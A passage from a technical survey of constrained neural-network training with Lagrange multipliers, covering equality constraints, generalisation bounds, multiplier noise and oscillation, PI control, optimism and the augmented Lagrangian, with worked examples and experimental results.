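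*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* replaces strict feasibility with a stronger condition. The problem must remain solvable, on both the population and the sample, after any small change in any direction to the constraint levels and targets. The error bound also gains a term. For inequalities, the proof tightened the constraints so that an imperfect network would still satisfy the original ones. This doesn't work for an equality, because a miss in either direction violates it, so the proof has to replace a network that slightly misses the target with one that meets it exactly.

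Let $r(\nu)$ be the greatest distance in parameter space from a nearly feasible network to the closest feasible one. If the model's output changes by at most $L_\theta$ times the change in its parameters, the additional error is $M L_\theta\, r(\nu)$. The distance $r(\nu)$ is zero when $\nu$ is zero, but it can be unbounded for larger $\nu$ unless the designer limits the size of the parameters. The additional error may be large for deep networks, because small changes to their parameters can change their output a lot.

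The paper tests the method on several problems, using single gradient steps instead of an oracle. On COMPAS, it required equal rates of positive predictions across groups, with sigmoids in place of counts. The equality version had the smallest differences between groups, but a pair of inequalities with a tolerance of 0.0001 did about as well. The practical advantage of the equality version is that it has no tolerance to choose. That choice matters, since a tolerance of 0.01 gave noticeably different results.

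Equality constraints can also set the rate itself. With a target of 0.5 for every group, the classifier was as accurate on test data as one that only had to treat the groups equally. With targets of 0.1 and 0.9, the classifiers gave nearly everyone the same answer.

Another experiment trained networks to solve a differential equation that describes how a wave travels, with the equation and its boundary conditions as constraints. In an easier version, the average error over five runs was 0.62% with constrained training and 2.46% with fixed penalties. In a harder version, the averages were 30.7% and 56.0%, but the standard deviations were about 25 percentage points, so five runs are weak evidence of a difference.

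The last test required a network to fit every class of training images perfectly. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it matched the accuracy of ordinary training, about 95%. On the 100-class version, it was about one percentage point less accurate than ordinary training. The multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the test errors of the individual classes, so they indicated which classes were hard. Training accuracy could not have shown this, because the network made almost no training errors.

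### Giving the players different data

A model that satisfies every constraint in training can still violate some of them on new data. Each multiplier stops rising once the model meets the corresponding constraint on the multiplier player's data. If the model player trains on the same data, a flexible model can satisfy the constraint partly by memorising examples. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) propose giving the two players separate datasets. The model player lowers its weighted loss on a training set, while the multiplier player measures violations on a validation set.

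Updating the multipliers on held-out data treats them like other settings tuned that way. If the model meets a constraint on the training set but not on the validation set, the multiplier keeps rising and forces the model to satisfy the constraint by a wider margin in training. The two players now optimize different functions, as in the proxy game, so the theory again uses low swap regret and a weight on the objective.

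The bound for this method does not depend on the size of the model. To prove it, Cotter and colleagues restrict the multipliers to a finite grid and assume an oracle that always returns the same model for the same multipliers. The training set alone then determines the model at each grid point. The validation set can influence only which of these models the algorithm visits, so there are at most as many candidate models as grid points.

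With probability $1-\delta$, every visited model's constraint values on the population and on $N$ validation examples differ by less than

$$B\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10b/\varepsilon)+\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $B$ is the range of a constraint loss, $b$ is the largest size of any loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy of the game. With $B=b=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$, four constraints and 10,000 validation examples, the difference is below 0.041, even for a network with a billion parameters. With 100 constraints it is below 0.19, because each extra multiplier gives the algorithm another way to overfit the validation set.

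The size of the model still affects the bound on the objective and whether the algorithm can satisfy the constraints on the validation set. In the theory, this second part requires some model to satisfy the constraints with a margin of more than twice the combined errors, including the training set's sampling error.

Cotter and colleagues tested simplified versions without the grid or the oracle. On simulated data, they required 97% recall, meaning that the classifier had to find 97% of the positive cases. Giving the two players separate datasets brought test recall closer to the requirement but slightly reduced accuracy. The improvement was largest for the largest network. They also used four real datasets, averaging over 100 random splits. To make the comparison fair, they let both players in the one-dataset version use all the data that the two-dataset version divided between them. The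 table gives test results for the proxy game. Violations are for the worst constraint, and negative values mean slack.

| Dataset | Violation, no constraints | Violation, one dataset | Violation, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime in US communities | 0.300 | 0.022 | −0.008 | 0.173 | 0.199 |
| Matching business records | 0.278 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.222 | 0.221 |
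| Adult | 0.075 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.156 | 0.169 |
| COMPAS | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 0.353 | 0.378 |

Separate datasets greatly reduced the violations on three of the four problems, but raised the error rate by 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points. Part of that increase probably comes from training the model on half as many examples. On the business records, both versions already violated the constraints in training, by 0.026 with one dataset and 0.040 with two, so generalisation was only part of the difficulty. The networks for Adult and COMPAS were made larger than necessary to encourage overfitting, and a simpler model might have benefited less from separate datasets.

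### Hundreds of small groups

Small groups make generalisation much harder, as experiments on pruning show. Pruning removes most of a network's weights so that it can run on a device such as a phone. A pruned network can keep nearly all of its overall accuracy and still become much worse for one group. *Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) therefore limits how much more accuracy each group may lose than the dataset as a whole. For example, if overall accuracy falls by 3 percentage points and the tolerance is 1 point, no group may lose more than 4.

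Accuracy is a count of correct predictions, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore use proxy constraints, in which the model player trains on a smooth loss instead. The method handled large networks and hundreds of groups with little additional computation. In one test, they removed 90% of the weights from a network that predicted race from photographs of faces. After ordinary retraining, accuracy had fallen about 10 percentage points more for the group labelled "Others" than it had overall. The constrained method kept the drops in accuracy much more similar across groups.

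Those figures are for the training data. Hashemizadeh and colleagues report that every method they tested, including their own, failed to reduce the disparities on new data. One likely reason is that even a pruned network can memorise the few training examples from a small group. A second dataset would help only if it contained enough members of each group. In a group with 20 validation examples, one changed prediction moves measured accuracy by 5 percentage points.

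### Noisy multipliers from small batches

During training, the multiplier player usually updates on even less data than this. If it updates after every batch of 128 examples, a group that makes up 2% of the population averages between two and three members per batch, and about 7.5% of batches have none. If the model is right for 90% of the group, an estimate from two or three people has a standard error of about 19 percentage points, which is far larger than a tolerance of 1 point.

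Errors in the batch estimates can keep a multiplier above zero on average even when the constraint needs no penalty, because a multiplier cannot fall below zero. Suppose the model meets a constraint exactly, the multiplier is zero, and two batches give violation estimates of $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. In that order, the multiplier rises to $0.2\eta_\lambda$ and returns to zero. In the opposite order, it stays at zero and then rises to $0.2\eta_\lambda$. Either way, its average over the two steps is $0.1\eta_\lambda$, although the two estimates average to zero.

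A smaller step size reduces this effect but makes the multipliers slower to respond to real violations. Elenter and colleagues show that, even with this noise, the best dual value found during training eventually comes within $\eta_\lambda S^2/2+\rho$ of the optimum, where $S^2$ bounds the average squared length of the vector of estimated constraint values and $\rho$ is the oracle's error. Their bound on the distance between the corresponding model's constraint values and those of $\phi^*$ grows with the same quantity. The constraint estimates must be unbiased, and computing them on batches independent of those used for the model step can ensure this.

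A designer can also make each estimate more accurate. Chamon and colleagues updated the multipliers only once per pass through the training data in their image experiments. Hashemizadeh and colleagues used replay buffers, which store recent measurements so that each update can use more than one batch. These buffers also improved an earlier method that required equal losses across groups. But measurements from old batches come from slightly older models, so estimates from a very long buffer would lag behind the current model. Ramirez and colleagues list fluctuating multipliers among the main obstacles to making constrained training routine. Multipliers can also oscillate without noise, a separate problem with its own remedies.

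### When the population changes

All of these bounds assume that new data come from the same population as the sample. Suppose a robot averages 15 unsafe events per episode on dry ground and 45 on wet ground, and one-third of its training episodes are wet. Its overall average is 25, which is exactly the limit. If half of the episodes are wet after deployment, the average rises to 30, even though the robot behaves the same way. More training data from the old mixture would not reveal the problem. Constraints with positive multipliers are especially vulnerable to such shifts, because the model meets them with no slack.

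Separate limits for wet and dry ground would protect against any change in the mixture of the two, but not against ice or a new kind of wet surface on which the robot does worse. A designer who anticipates a change and can sample data from the new conditions can add a constraint for them, and the theorem of Chamon and colleagues allows each constraint to have its own population.

They used this to protect an image classifier against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the pixels chosen to cause errors. An ordinary network classified 85.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but perturbations of 1% of the pixel range reduced this to less than 15%. The constrained network was trained to minimise the loss on clean images subject to a limit on the loss for perturbed ones. It was much more robust than the ordinary network. It was also more accurate on clean images than a network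 trained only on perturbed ones, but training it took two to five times as many passes through the data. The multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5.

### Do penalties generalise any better?

A constraint may fail on new data, which arguably makes it much less appealing. Ramirez and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that requirements enforced through fixed penalties need not generalise any better. Chamon and colleagues add that the guarantees of standard learning theory apply to the penalised loss as a whole, not to each requirement within it.

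The reply is sound, but it shows only that both approaches have the same difficulty. If the sample averages are accurate for every parameter setting, they are accurate for any network, whether it was trained with fixed penalties or with multipliers. A penalty can still appear to generalise better if its weight happens to be high enough to keep the model well inside the limit. The hinge constraints in the Adult experiment also produced an accidental margin. With a constraint, the designer can choose the margin deliberately and use held-out data to check whether it is large enough.

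## Why the multipliers oscillate and how to damp them

Gradient descent-ascent can circle a solution forever, even when the problem is convex and every constraint value is exact. The average iterate may then be close to the solution while the last iterate, which most people deploy, keeps moving in and out of the feasible set. This happens because the multiplier depends on the sum of past violations and so reacts late. Changing the multiplier's update rule or adding a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian can damp the oscillation. For the usual way of training neural networks, these two remedies are almost the same method.

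### A game that spirals outwards

Consider minimising $-x$ subject to $x\le1$. The Lagrangian is $-x+\lambda(x-1)$, and its saddle point is $x=1$, $\lambda=1$. Let $u=x-1$ and $v=\lambda-1$ be the two players' distances from that point. If both players step at the same time with step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$u\leftarrow u-\eta v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta u.$$

The new squared distance from the saddle point is $(u-\eta v)^2+(v+\eta u)^2=(1+\eta^2)(u^2+v^2)$, so every step multiplies the distance by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$ the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. A smaller step size only delays this: with $\eta=0.01$, the same growth takes about 10,000 steps. Starting from $x=1.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the first loop looks like this:

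| Step | $x$ | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.54 |
| 32 | 0.41 | 0.97 |
| 47 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 63 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

After 100 steps $x$ is 0.30 and $\lambda$ is 0.58, but their averages over the run are 0.96 and 1.12. Each step changes the multiplier by $\eta$ times the violation, so the average violation over $T$ steps is $(\lambda_T-\lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. If the multiplier stays bounded, this average must shrink as $T$ grows, which is why the average of $x$ is close to 1.

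In this example the multiplier stays bounded because it cannot fall below zero. It first reaches zero in the third loop, and the oscillations then stop growing. From then on, $x$ and the multiplier repeat a loop of about 65 steps, in which $x$ swings between roughly −0.3 and 2.1 and averages about 0.94.

The players can also take turns, with the multiplier updated first and the model player responding to its new value. This stops the distance from growing, but the players still circle. The quantity $u^2+v^2+\eta uv$ now stays constant, so from the same starting point the distance always stays between 0.49 and 0.51. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, recommend alternating steps because they are more stable and need no extra computation. The Lagrangian is linear in the multipliers, so the program can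 reuse the constraint values and gradients it already has.

Similar behaviour occurs in many zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that results on low-regret algorithms usually show convergence only for the average of the iterates, while the last iterate commonly diverges or cycles.

Results are usually averaged over several runs, which can hide the oscillation. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker with a limit on its height. Training looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. The final policy was whichever behavior it was showing when training stopped.

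### Why the multiplier overshoots

The standard multiplier update is a form of integral control, in which the control signal is proportional to the accumulated error. A heater controlled this way raises its power for as long as the room is too cold, so its power peaks just as the room reaches the right temperature. The room then overheats until the accumulated error has fallen. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) made this connection in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* and used it to design better updates.

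The table shows the same delay. The multiplier climbs for 16 steps, while $x$ is above 1, and peaks at about 1.54 just as the violation ends. The high multiplier then pushes $x$ down to 0.41 before returning to 1. The multiplier lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle, and Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag when they trained simulated robots.

Not every problem oscillates like this. The earlier example of minimising $x^2$ settled down when the step sizes were moderate. Platt and Barr's analysis explains the difference. For one constraint $g$ and very small steps, the model's parameters obey

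$$\ddot\theta+A\dot\theta+\alpha\,g(\theta)\nabla g(\theta)=0,\qquad A=\nabla^2g_0+\lambda\nabla^2g,$$

where the dots denote rates of change over training time, $\nabla^2$ denotes a function's curvature, and $\alpha$ is the multiplier's speed relative to the model's. This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $A$ as the friction. In the $x^2$ problem the friction is 2, but when the objective is $-x$ it is zero, so nothing slows the oscillation. In a neural network, $A$ can even be negative in some directions, which adds energy to the motion.

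One crude remedy is to reset a multiplier to zero as soon as the model strictly satisfies its constraint. Some of Sohrabi's co-authors proposed these "dual restarts" in 2022 to stop models from overshooting into the feasible set. A restart is the multiplier player's best reply to a feasible model, but it discards the multiplier's correct value when the solution lies exactly on the limit. In the $-x$ example, the multiplier would have to climb from zero after each restart, and $x$ would exceed the limit in about nine steps out of ten. Sohrabi and colleagues add that a noisy estimate can trigger a restart when the model is not feasible.

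### Proportional and derivative terms

Most industrial controllers also respond to the current error and to its rate of change. Stooke and colleagues apply such a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller to the multiplier. With $g_t$ as the constraint value at step $t$, their rule is

$$I_t=\max\{0,\,I_{t-1}+g_t\},$$
$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\big\{0,\;K_I I_t+K_P\,g_t+K_D\max\{0,\,g_t-g_{t-1}\}\big\}.$$

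Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero recovers the standard update. The integral term is still necessary because the violation is zero at a solution on the constraint boundary, so only the accumulated sum can keep the multiplier positive.

The effect of the proportional term is easier to see when the rule is written as a change from one step to the next. Without the derivative term, and ignoring the inner maximum, it becomes

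$$\lambda_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;\lambda_t+\eta_\lambda\,g_t+\omega\,(g_t-g_{t-1})\},$$

with $\eta_\lambda=K_I$ and $\omega=K_P$. Suppose the violation falls from 0.5 to 0.4, with $\eta_\lambda=0.1$ and $\omega=1$. The standard update would raise the multiplier by 0.04, but this one lowers it by 0.06. The price starts to fall while the model is still infeasible, which reduces the overshoot. If the violation grew from 0.4 to 0.5, the multiplier would rise by 0.15 instead of 0.05.

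In the spring equation, the proportional term changes the friction from $A$ to $A+\omega\nabla g\nabla g^\top$. The extra friction is never negative, and it acts only on movements that change the constraint value.

The derivative term slows any movement that changes the constraint value and leaves movement along the constraint surface unaffected, as *SPPID* (Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues, 2026) shows for equality constraints and very small steps. For one constraint, the slowdown factor is $1+K_D\|\nabla g\|^2$. As $K_D$ grows without limit, the model can only move along the surface, as if every gradient step were projected onto it. Stooke and colleagues warn that derivative control may be unstable, and their rule uses it only when the constraint value is rising.

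Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training by carrying part of each step over to the next, makes oscillation worse when the multiplier player uses it. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that momentum is a special case of their own update, $\nu$PI, which applies the proportional gain to a moving average of the violations. With momentum $\beta$ and step size $\alpha$, the equivalent gains for the standard form, Polyak momentum, are

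$$K_I=\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta},\qquad K_P=-\frac{\alpha\beta}{(1-\beta)^2}.$$

The usual positive momentum therefore gives a negative proportional gain, so the multiplier rises faster when the violation is shrinking. Negative momentum makes the gain positive, as damping requires, but its effect is limited. The ratio $K_P/K_I$ is $-\beta/(1-\beta)$, which stays below one half for any $\beta$ above −1, compared with 10 in the numerical example above.

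### How PI updates performed

Sohrabi and colleagues tested $\nu$PI on three problems. One was training a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Every training example has its own constraint, and the correct multipliers can be computed exactly. They used a grid search to find the best settings for each method. Every method that did not diverge classified the data perfectly, but only $\nu$PI found the correct multipliers and removed all constraint violations.

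Another test pruned an image classifier with the constraint that each layer keep at most 30% of its channels. The table gives averages over five runs on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are in percentage points, and a negative violation means a layer kept fewer channels than the limit allowed.

| Multiplier update | Test accuracy | Lowest violation in any layer | Highest violation in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
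| Gradient ascent | 84.1% | −27.8 | −5.2 |
| Momentum of 0.3 | 82.5% | −26.3 | −2.3 |
| Momentum of −0.5 | 83.6% | −26.5 | −7.9 |
| Dual restarts | 85.3% | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| $\nu$PI | 86.2% | −1.7 | 0.1 |

Gradient ascent left one layer with only about 2% of its channels, which wasted capacity that the constraint permitted. $\nu$PI kept every layer close to the limit with a single gain. All the methods used the same step size, so gradient ascent might have done better with a step size tuned for it. Raising the proportional gain steadily reduced the overshoot, until the model no longer reached the limit. An engineer can therefore find a good gain by repeatedly halving the range, without a full grid search.

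The third test required equal rates of positive predictions for ten groups in the Adult data, and $\nu$PI's advantage was smaller. Gradient ascent and $\nu$PI both reduced the largest violation from 20% to about 1.7%. $\nu$PI reached 92.4% training accuracy, against 89% for gradient ascent, but only when it averaged the violations over many updates. Without averaging, the proportional term amplified the noise and the multipliers became unstable, which is a drawback when the constraint values come from small batches.

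Several constraints can also interact. *LOCU* evaluated PID updates on a reinforcement learning task where multiple constraints affected the same policy. In *LOCU* (2026), only a narrow range of gains kept the costs fairly steady near their limits, although earlier tests with one constraint had suggested that the method was robust. (Stooke and colleagues' own tests belong with the other results on safety in reinforcement learning.)

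### Optimism

Game theorists arrived at almost the same update from another direction. An optimistic player assumes that its next gradient will differ from the current one by as much as the current one differed from the last. It therefore steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier player, the gradient is the constraint value, so the step is

$$\eta_\lambda(2g_t-g_{t-1})=\eta_\lambda\,g_t+\eta_\lambda(g_t-g_{t-1}).$$

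This is the PI update with $\omega=\eta_\lambda$. Generalised optimism allows any positive $\omega$, which makes it identical to the PI update, so researchers call the algorithm both "dual optimistic ascent" and "PI control".

If both players are optimistic in the $-x$ example, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 0.995 per step when $\eta=0.1$. Daskalakis and Panageas prove a similar result for players who choose probabilities and use multiplicative updates, such as the exponentiated gradient used in fair classification. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the last iterate of the optimistic version converges to it for a small enough fixed step size. The proof does not include an explicit bound on the step size.

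Making both players optimistic would mean changing the optimiser that trains the model, which engineers have often tuned carefully. Changing only the multiplier update would be simpler, but Moskovitz and colleagues prove that one optimistic player is not always enough for convergence. Their result concerns simultaneous steps with an optimism weight $\omega$ equal to the step size, so it does not contradict the good performance of PI control. In the $-x$ example with those settings, the distance from the solution grows by a factor of about 1.00005 per step, so the players move almost in a circle. If they alternate instead, the distance is multiplied by about 0.995 at each step. Simultaneous steps also converge when $\omega$ is larger. With $\omega=1$, the factor is about 0.949.

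### Adding a quadratic penalty

The augmented Lagrangian damps the game by changing the function that the players play on. Hestenes and Powell each published the idea in 1969, and Rockafellar developed the version for inequalities in the following years. For a penalty coefficient $c>0$, the function is

$$\mathcal L_c(\theta,\lambda)=g_0(\theta)+\frac1{2c}\sum_i\Big(\max\{0,\lambda_i+c\,g_i(\theta)\}^2-\lambda_i^2\Big).$$

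When $\lambda_i+c\,g_i$ is positive, constraint $i$ contributes $\lambda_ig_i+\tfrac c2g_i^2$, the ordinary Lagrangian term plus a quadratic penalty. If the model satisfies the constraint with enough slack to make $\lambda_i+c\,g_i$ zero or negative, the contribution no longer depends on the model, so the penalty does not push the model further into the feasible set.

In the $-x$ example with $c=1$, the augmented Lagrangian near the solution is $-x+\lambda(x-1)+\tfrac12(x-1)^2$. Simultaneous steps now give

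$$u\leftarrow(1-\eta)u-\eta v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta u.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the distance to the saddle point shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{0.91}$, or about 0.954, per step in the long run. Starting again from $x=1.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the players reach $x=0.995$ and $\lambda=1.002$ after 100 steps. The penalty does not move the saddle point, because the penalty and its slope are both zero at $x=1$.

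The classical algorithm, the method of multipliers, repeatedly minimises the augmented Lagrangian completely, then adds $c\,g_i$ to each multiplier. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 in the example, the model player chooses $x=2$ and the multiplier rises to 1. In the next round, the model player chooses $x=1$, the solution. This algorithm would not work with the plain Lagrangian, which is a sloping straight line with no minimum unless $\lambda=1$. With neural networks, each player again takes one gradient step at a time instead.

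### One algorithm in two forms

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that, for equality constraints, dual optimistic ascent on the plain Lagrangian produces the same sequence of models as gradient descent-ascent on the augmented Lagrangian, if $\omega=c$ and the multipliers start at matching values. The first algorithm updates the multipliers before the model, and the second updates them after.

The proof is short. For an equality constraint $h(\theta)=0$, the gradient of the augmented Lagrangian with respect to the model is

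$$\nabla g_0(\theta_t)+\big(\mu_t+c\,h(\theta_t)\big)\nabla h(\theta_t),$$

where $\mu_t$ is the multiplier, which may be negative. The model player therefore acts as if it faced the plain Lagrangian at the price $\tilde\mu_{t+1}=\mu_t+c\,h(\theta_t)$. Since the standard update gives $\mu_t=\mu_{t-1}+\eta_\lambda h(\theta_t)$, this price changes by

$$\tilde\mu_{t+1}-\tilde\mu_t=\eta_\lambda h(\theta_t)+c\,\big(h(\theta_t)-h(\theta_{t-1})\big),$$

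which is the optimistic update with $\omega=c$. Both algorithms hand the same gradients to the model's optimiser, so the result also holds for Adam, the adaptive method that trains most neural networks.

For inequalities, the sequences can differ because the optimistic update takes the maximum with zero once and the augmented version takes it twice. For example, if a constraint has plenty of slack, the augmented version scales any remaining multiplier by $1-\eta_\lambda/c$ at each step, while optimistic ascent lowers it by an amount that depends on the slack. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that the two algorithms still converge locally to the same points, provided that every constraint that holds with equality has a positive multiplier. Centorrino and colleagues get a full match for inequalities too, in the limit of very small steps, by using a PI controller whose accumulated sum decays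 to zero while the multiplier is at zero.

### Solutions that the plain method cannot reach

Damping also lets the method reach more solutions. The earlier problem of minimising $-x^2$ with $x$ between −0.5 and 0.5 has a solution at $x=0.5$, where the multiplier is 1. The plain Lagrangian curves downwards there, so the solution is a maximum for the model player. If simultaneous steps with $\eta=0.1$ start near this solution, their distance from it grows by a factor of about 1.1 per step.

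Augmentation adds $c$ to the curvature, which becomes $c-2$, so the solution is a local minimum of the augmented Lagrangian for any $c$ above 2. With $c=3$, the game near $x=0.5$ has the same dynamics as the $-x$ example with $c=1$, and the distance shrinks by a factor of about 0.954 per step. By the equivalence, optimism on the multipliers alone also makes this solution reachable.

Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove this for a broad class of solutions. Three conditions must hold at the solution:

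1. Every constraint that holds exactly has a positive multiplier.
2. The gradients of those constraints are linearly independent.
3. The Lagrangian curves strictly upwards in every direction that leaves those constraints unchanged.

For any such local solution, dual optimistic ascent converges to it from nearby if $\omega$ is large enough and the step sizes are small enough. Its distance from the solution eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step. Under the first two conditions, the algorithm has no other stable points, so optimism does not make it converge to spurious ones. This does not guarantee that training will get close to a solution, or that the solution it finds is the best one.

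Many neural networks fail the third condition. In a network with rectified linear units, the most common kind, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's output. The Lagrangian is therefore flat in that direction, unless training also penalises large weights. The theorem explains why optimism helps, but it doesn't guarantee convergence for a typical large network.

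### Too much damping

A larger $\omega$ makes more solutions stable and eventually stops the oscillation altogether, but it can also slow training down. With alternating steps of 0.1, the distance in the $-x$ example changes by the following factors per step in the long run:

| $\omega$ | Factor per step | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | circles forever |
| 1 | 0.949 | oscillates and converges |
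| 1.9 | 0.900 | converges without oscillating |
| 5 | 0.980 | converges slowly |
| 10 | 0.990 | converges more slowly |
| 20 | 1.005 | diverges |

When $\omega$ is very large, the proportional term holds $x$ so close to the limit that the violation almost vanishes. The accumulated sum grows only by adding up this small violation, so the multiplier takes a long time to reach its correct value. At $\omega=20$, the reaction to each change in the violation is so strong that it overshoots by more every time.

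With many parameters, the large penalty also makes the problem ill-conditioned, meaning that it curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. Suppose $c=1{,}000$ and the constraint's gradient has length 1. The curvature across the constraint is then about 1,000, so the step size must be below about 0.002 for gradient descent to be stable. With a step size of 0.001, an error in a direction that doesn't affect the constraint and has a curvature of 1 takes about 700 steps to halve.

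The best value of $\omega$ depends on the solution, which is not known in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien suggest adjusting $\omega$ with a standard schedule for $c$, which raises the value only when the violation stops falling fast enough. They tested this on a one-parameter problem, minimising $x^2/2$ subject to $e^x=e$, whose solution is $x=1$. The schedule doubled $\omega$ whenever the violation had not fallen by at least 1% since the previous step, unless the violation was already below 0.01. With $\omega$ fixed at 1, $x$ overshot the solution, but with the schedule it did not. They also confirmed that the two algorithms produce identical values of $x$ on this problem.

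These experiments illustrate the theorems but provide little evidence about large networks. The best evidence here on large networks comes from Sohrabi and colleagues. A schedule that reacts to every step could also raise $\omega$ too far, because batch noise can look like a lack of progress.

### Where the equivalence ends

The proof relies on the model player taking one gradient step per multiplier update. If it takes several, only the first uses the multiplier value that matches the augmented Lagrangian. The multiplier stays fixed during the remaining steps, so the model player is then minimising the plain Lagrangian. In the $-x$ example, if the multiplier is held at 1.2, repeated steps carry $x$ towards minus infinity, whereas the augmented Lagrangian with $c=1$ and the same multiplier has a minimum at $x=0.8$.

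The equivalence also fails for optimisers that use curvature, because the two methods have the same gradients but only the augmented Lagrangian includes the curvature of the penalty. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in both cases. For ordinary training with one step at a time, the optimistic form is often more convenient because it changes only the multiplier update.

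Global convergence guarantees also cover far fewer problems than local ones. Dual optimistic ascent is guaranteed to converge from any starting point if the objective is smooth and convex, the constraints are independent linear equations, and the solution is unique. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien leave open whether this guarantee extends to convex problems with inequality constraints.

### One feasible model without averaging

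Augmentation can also remove the need for a randomised model. In the earlier two-model game, repeated play on the plain Lagrangian never settled on A or B. With a multiplier of zero and $c=3$, the augmented Lagrangian is 1.5 for A, which violates the constraint by 1, and 1 for B, which satisfies it. The model player's best reply is therefore B, and the value equals the best feasible loss, so there is no duality gap.

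Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, generalise this to learning problems. They prove that the augmented problem has no duality gap if the objective is bounded below, the losses are continuous, the set of permitted parameters is closed, and the set of nearly feasible parameters with a low enough objective is closed and bounded. For finite multipliers and a finite penalty to be optimal, the losses must also be twice differentiable and satisfy conditions on gradients and curvature like those above.

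Their bound on new data has no term for the network's limited flexibility. If the sampling error is at most $\zeta$ for every loss, the solution on the sample violates each constraint by at most $\zeta$ on the population, and its objective is within

$$(2+\Lambda)\zeta+\alpha m\zeta^2$$

of the best feasible network's. Here $\Lambda$ is the largest sum of optimal multipliers, $\alpha$ is the largest optimal penalty coefficient, and $m$ is the number of constraints. With $\Lambda=10$, $\alpha=10$, one constraint and $\zeta=0.01$, the bound is 0.121. The corresponding bound for the plain Lagrangian was 0.22, because it also included an approximation error of 0.01.

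Boero and colleagues then prove that the models themselves become feasible during training and that their objectives approach the optimum, without averaging or random draws. The proof requires that the multipliers stay bounded, that the multipliers and penalties approach their best values, and that the model player minimises the augmented Lagrangian with an error that shrinks to zero. The last condition is a stricter form of the best-response oracle, and deep networks do not satisfy it. Rectified linear units also cause problems, because they are not twice differentiable and their weights can be rescaled without limit.

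The experiment used COMPAS, with the same kind of constraints as the test by Elenter and colleagues. The augmented version had smoother multipliers and slightly higher test accuracy than the plain Lagrangian's last model. Switching the recorded gender changed 1.5% of the augmented version's predictions, against 7.6% for the plain version. Drawing at random from the plain version's models worked about as well as using the augmented version's last model, but required storing all the plain version's models. Both versions used the same settings, so a better-tuned plain Lagrangian might have narrowed the difference. The experiment also covered only one dataset.

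*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar guarantee for the final policy in reinforcement learning. With an oracle, the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a target error of $\varepsilon$. For problems small enough to store separate action probabilities for every state, the paper replaces the oracle with an explicit algorithm, but the bound on gradient evaluations then grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, so halving the target error multiplies it by 64.

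## How hard the game is to solve in the worst case

The augmented Lagrangian's local convergence theorem applies only when training starts near a solution, and the regret bounds assume an oracle for the model step. Without a nearby start or an oracle, the difficulty of solving the game depends on its form. In general smooth games, even a weak kind of local equilibrium can take exponentially many gradient evaluations to find. The Lagrangian game is easier because it is linear in the multipliers. Gradient methods reach a stationary point in a polynomial number of steps, but that point may violate the constraints.

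### Local solutions

One player chooses $x$ to minimise $f(x,y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. A saddle point may not exist. For example, if $f=(x-y)^2$ and $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, the minimiser wants to match the maximiser and the maximiser wants to get away, so one of them can always gain by moving. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) proves that even deciding whether an approximate saddle point exists is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

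They therefore study a local version. A pair $(x^*,y^*)$ is an approximate local min-max point if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$:

$$f(x^*,y^*)\le f(x,y^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*,y^*)\ge f(x^*,y)-\varepsilon,$$

for all permitted $x$ and $y$ within $\delta$ of $x^*$ and $y^*$. In the matching game, $x=y=0.5$ qualifies with $\delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, although the maximiser could gain 0.25 by jumping to either end.

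The difficulty of the problem depends on $\delta$. Suppose $f$ changes by at most $G$ times the distance moved, and its gradient by at most $\ell$ times that distance. If $\delta$ is below $\varepsilon/G$, every point is a solution. If $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\ell}$, a solution always exists, and finding one is computationally equivalent to finding a stationary point, meaning a pair that a step of projected gradient descent-ascent barely moves. The later results use the stationary-point form.

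### Problems that always have a solution

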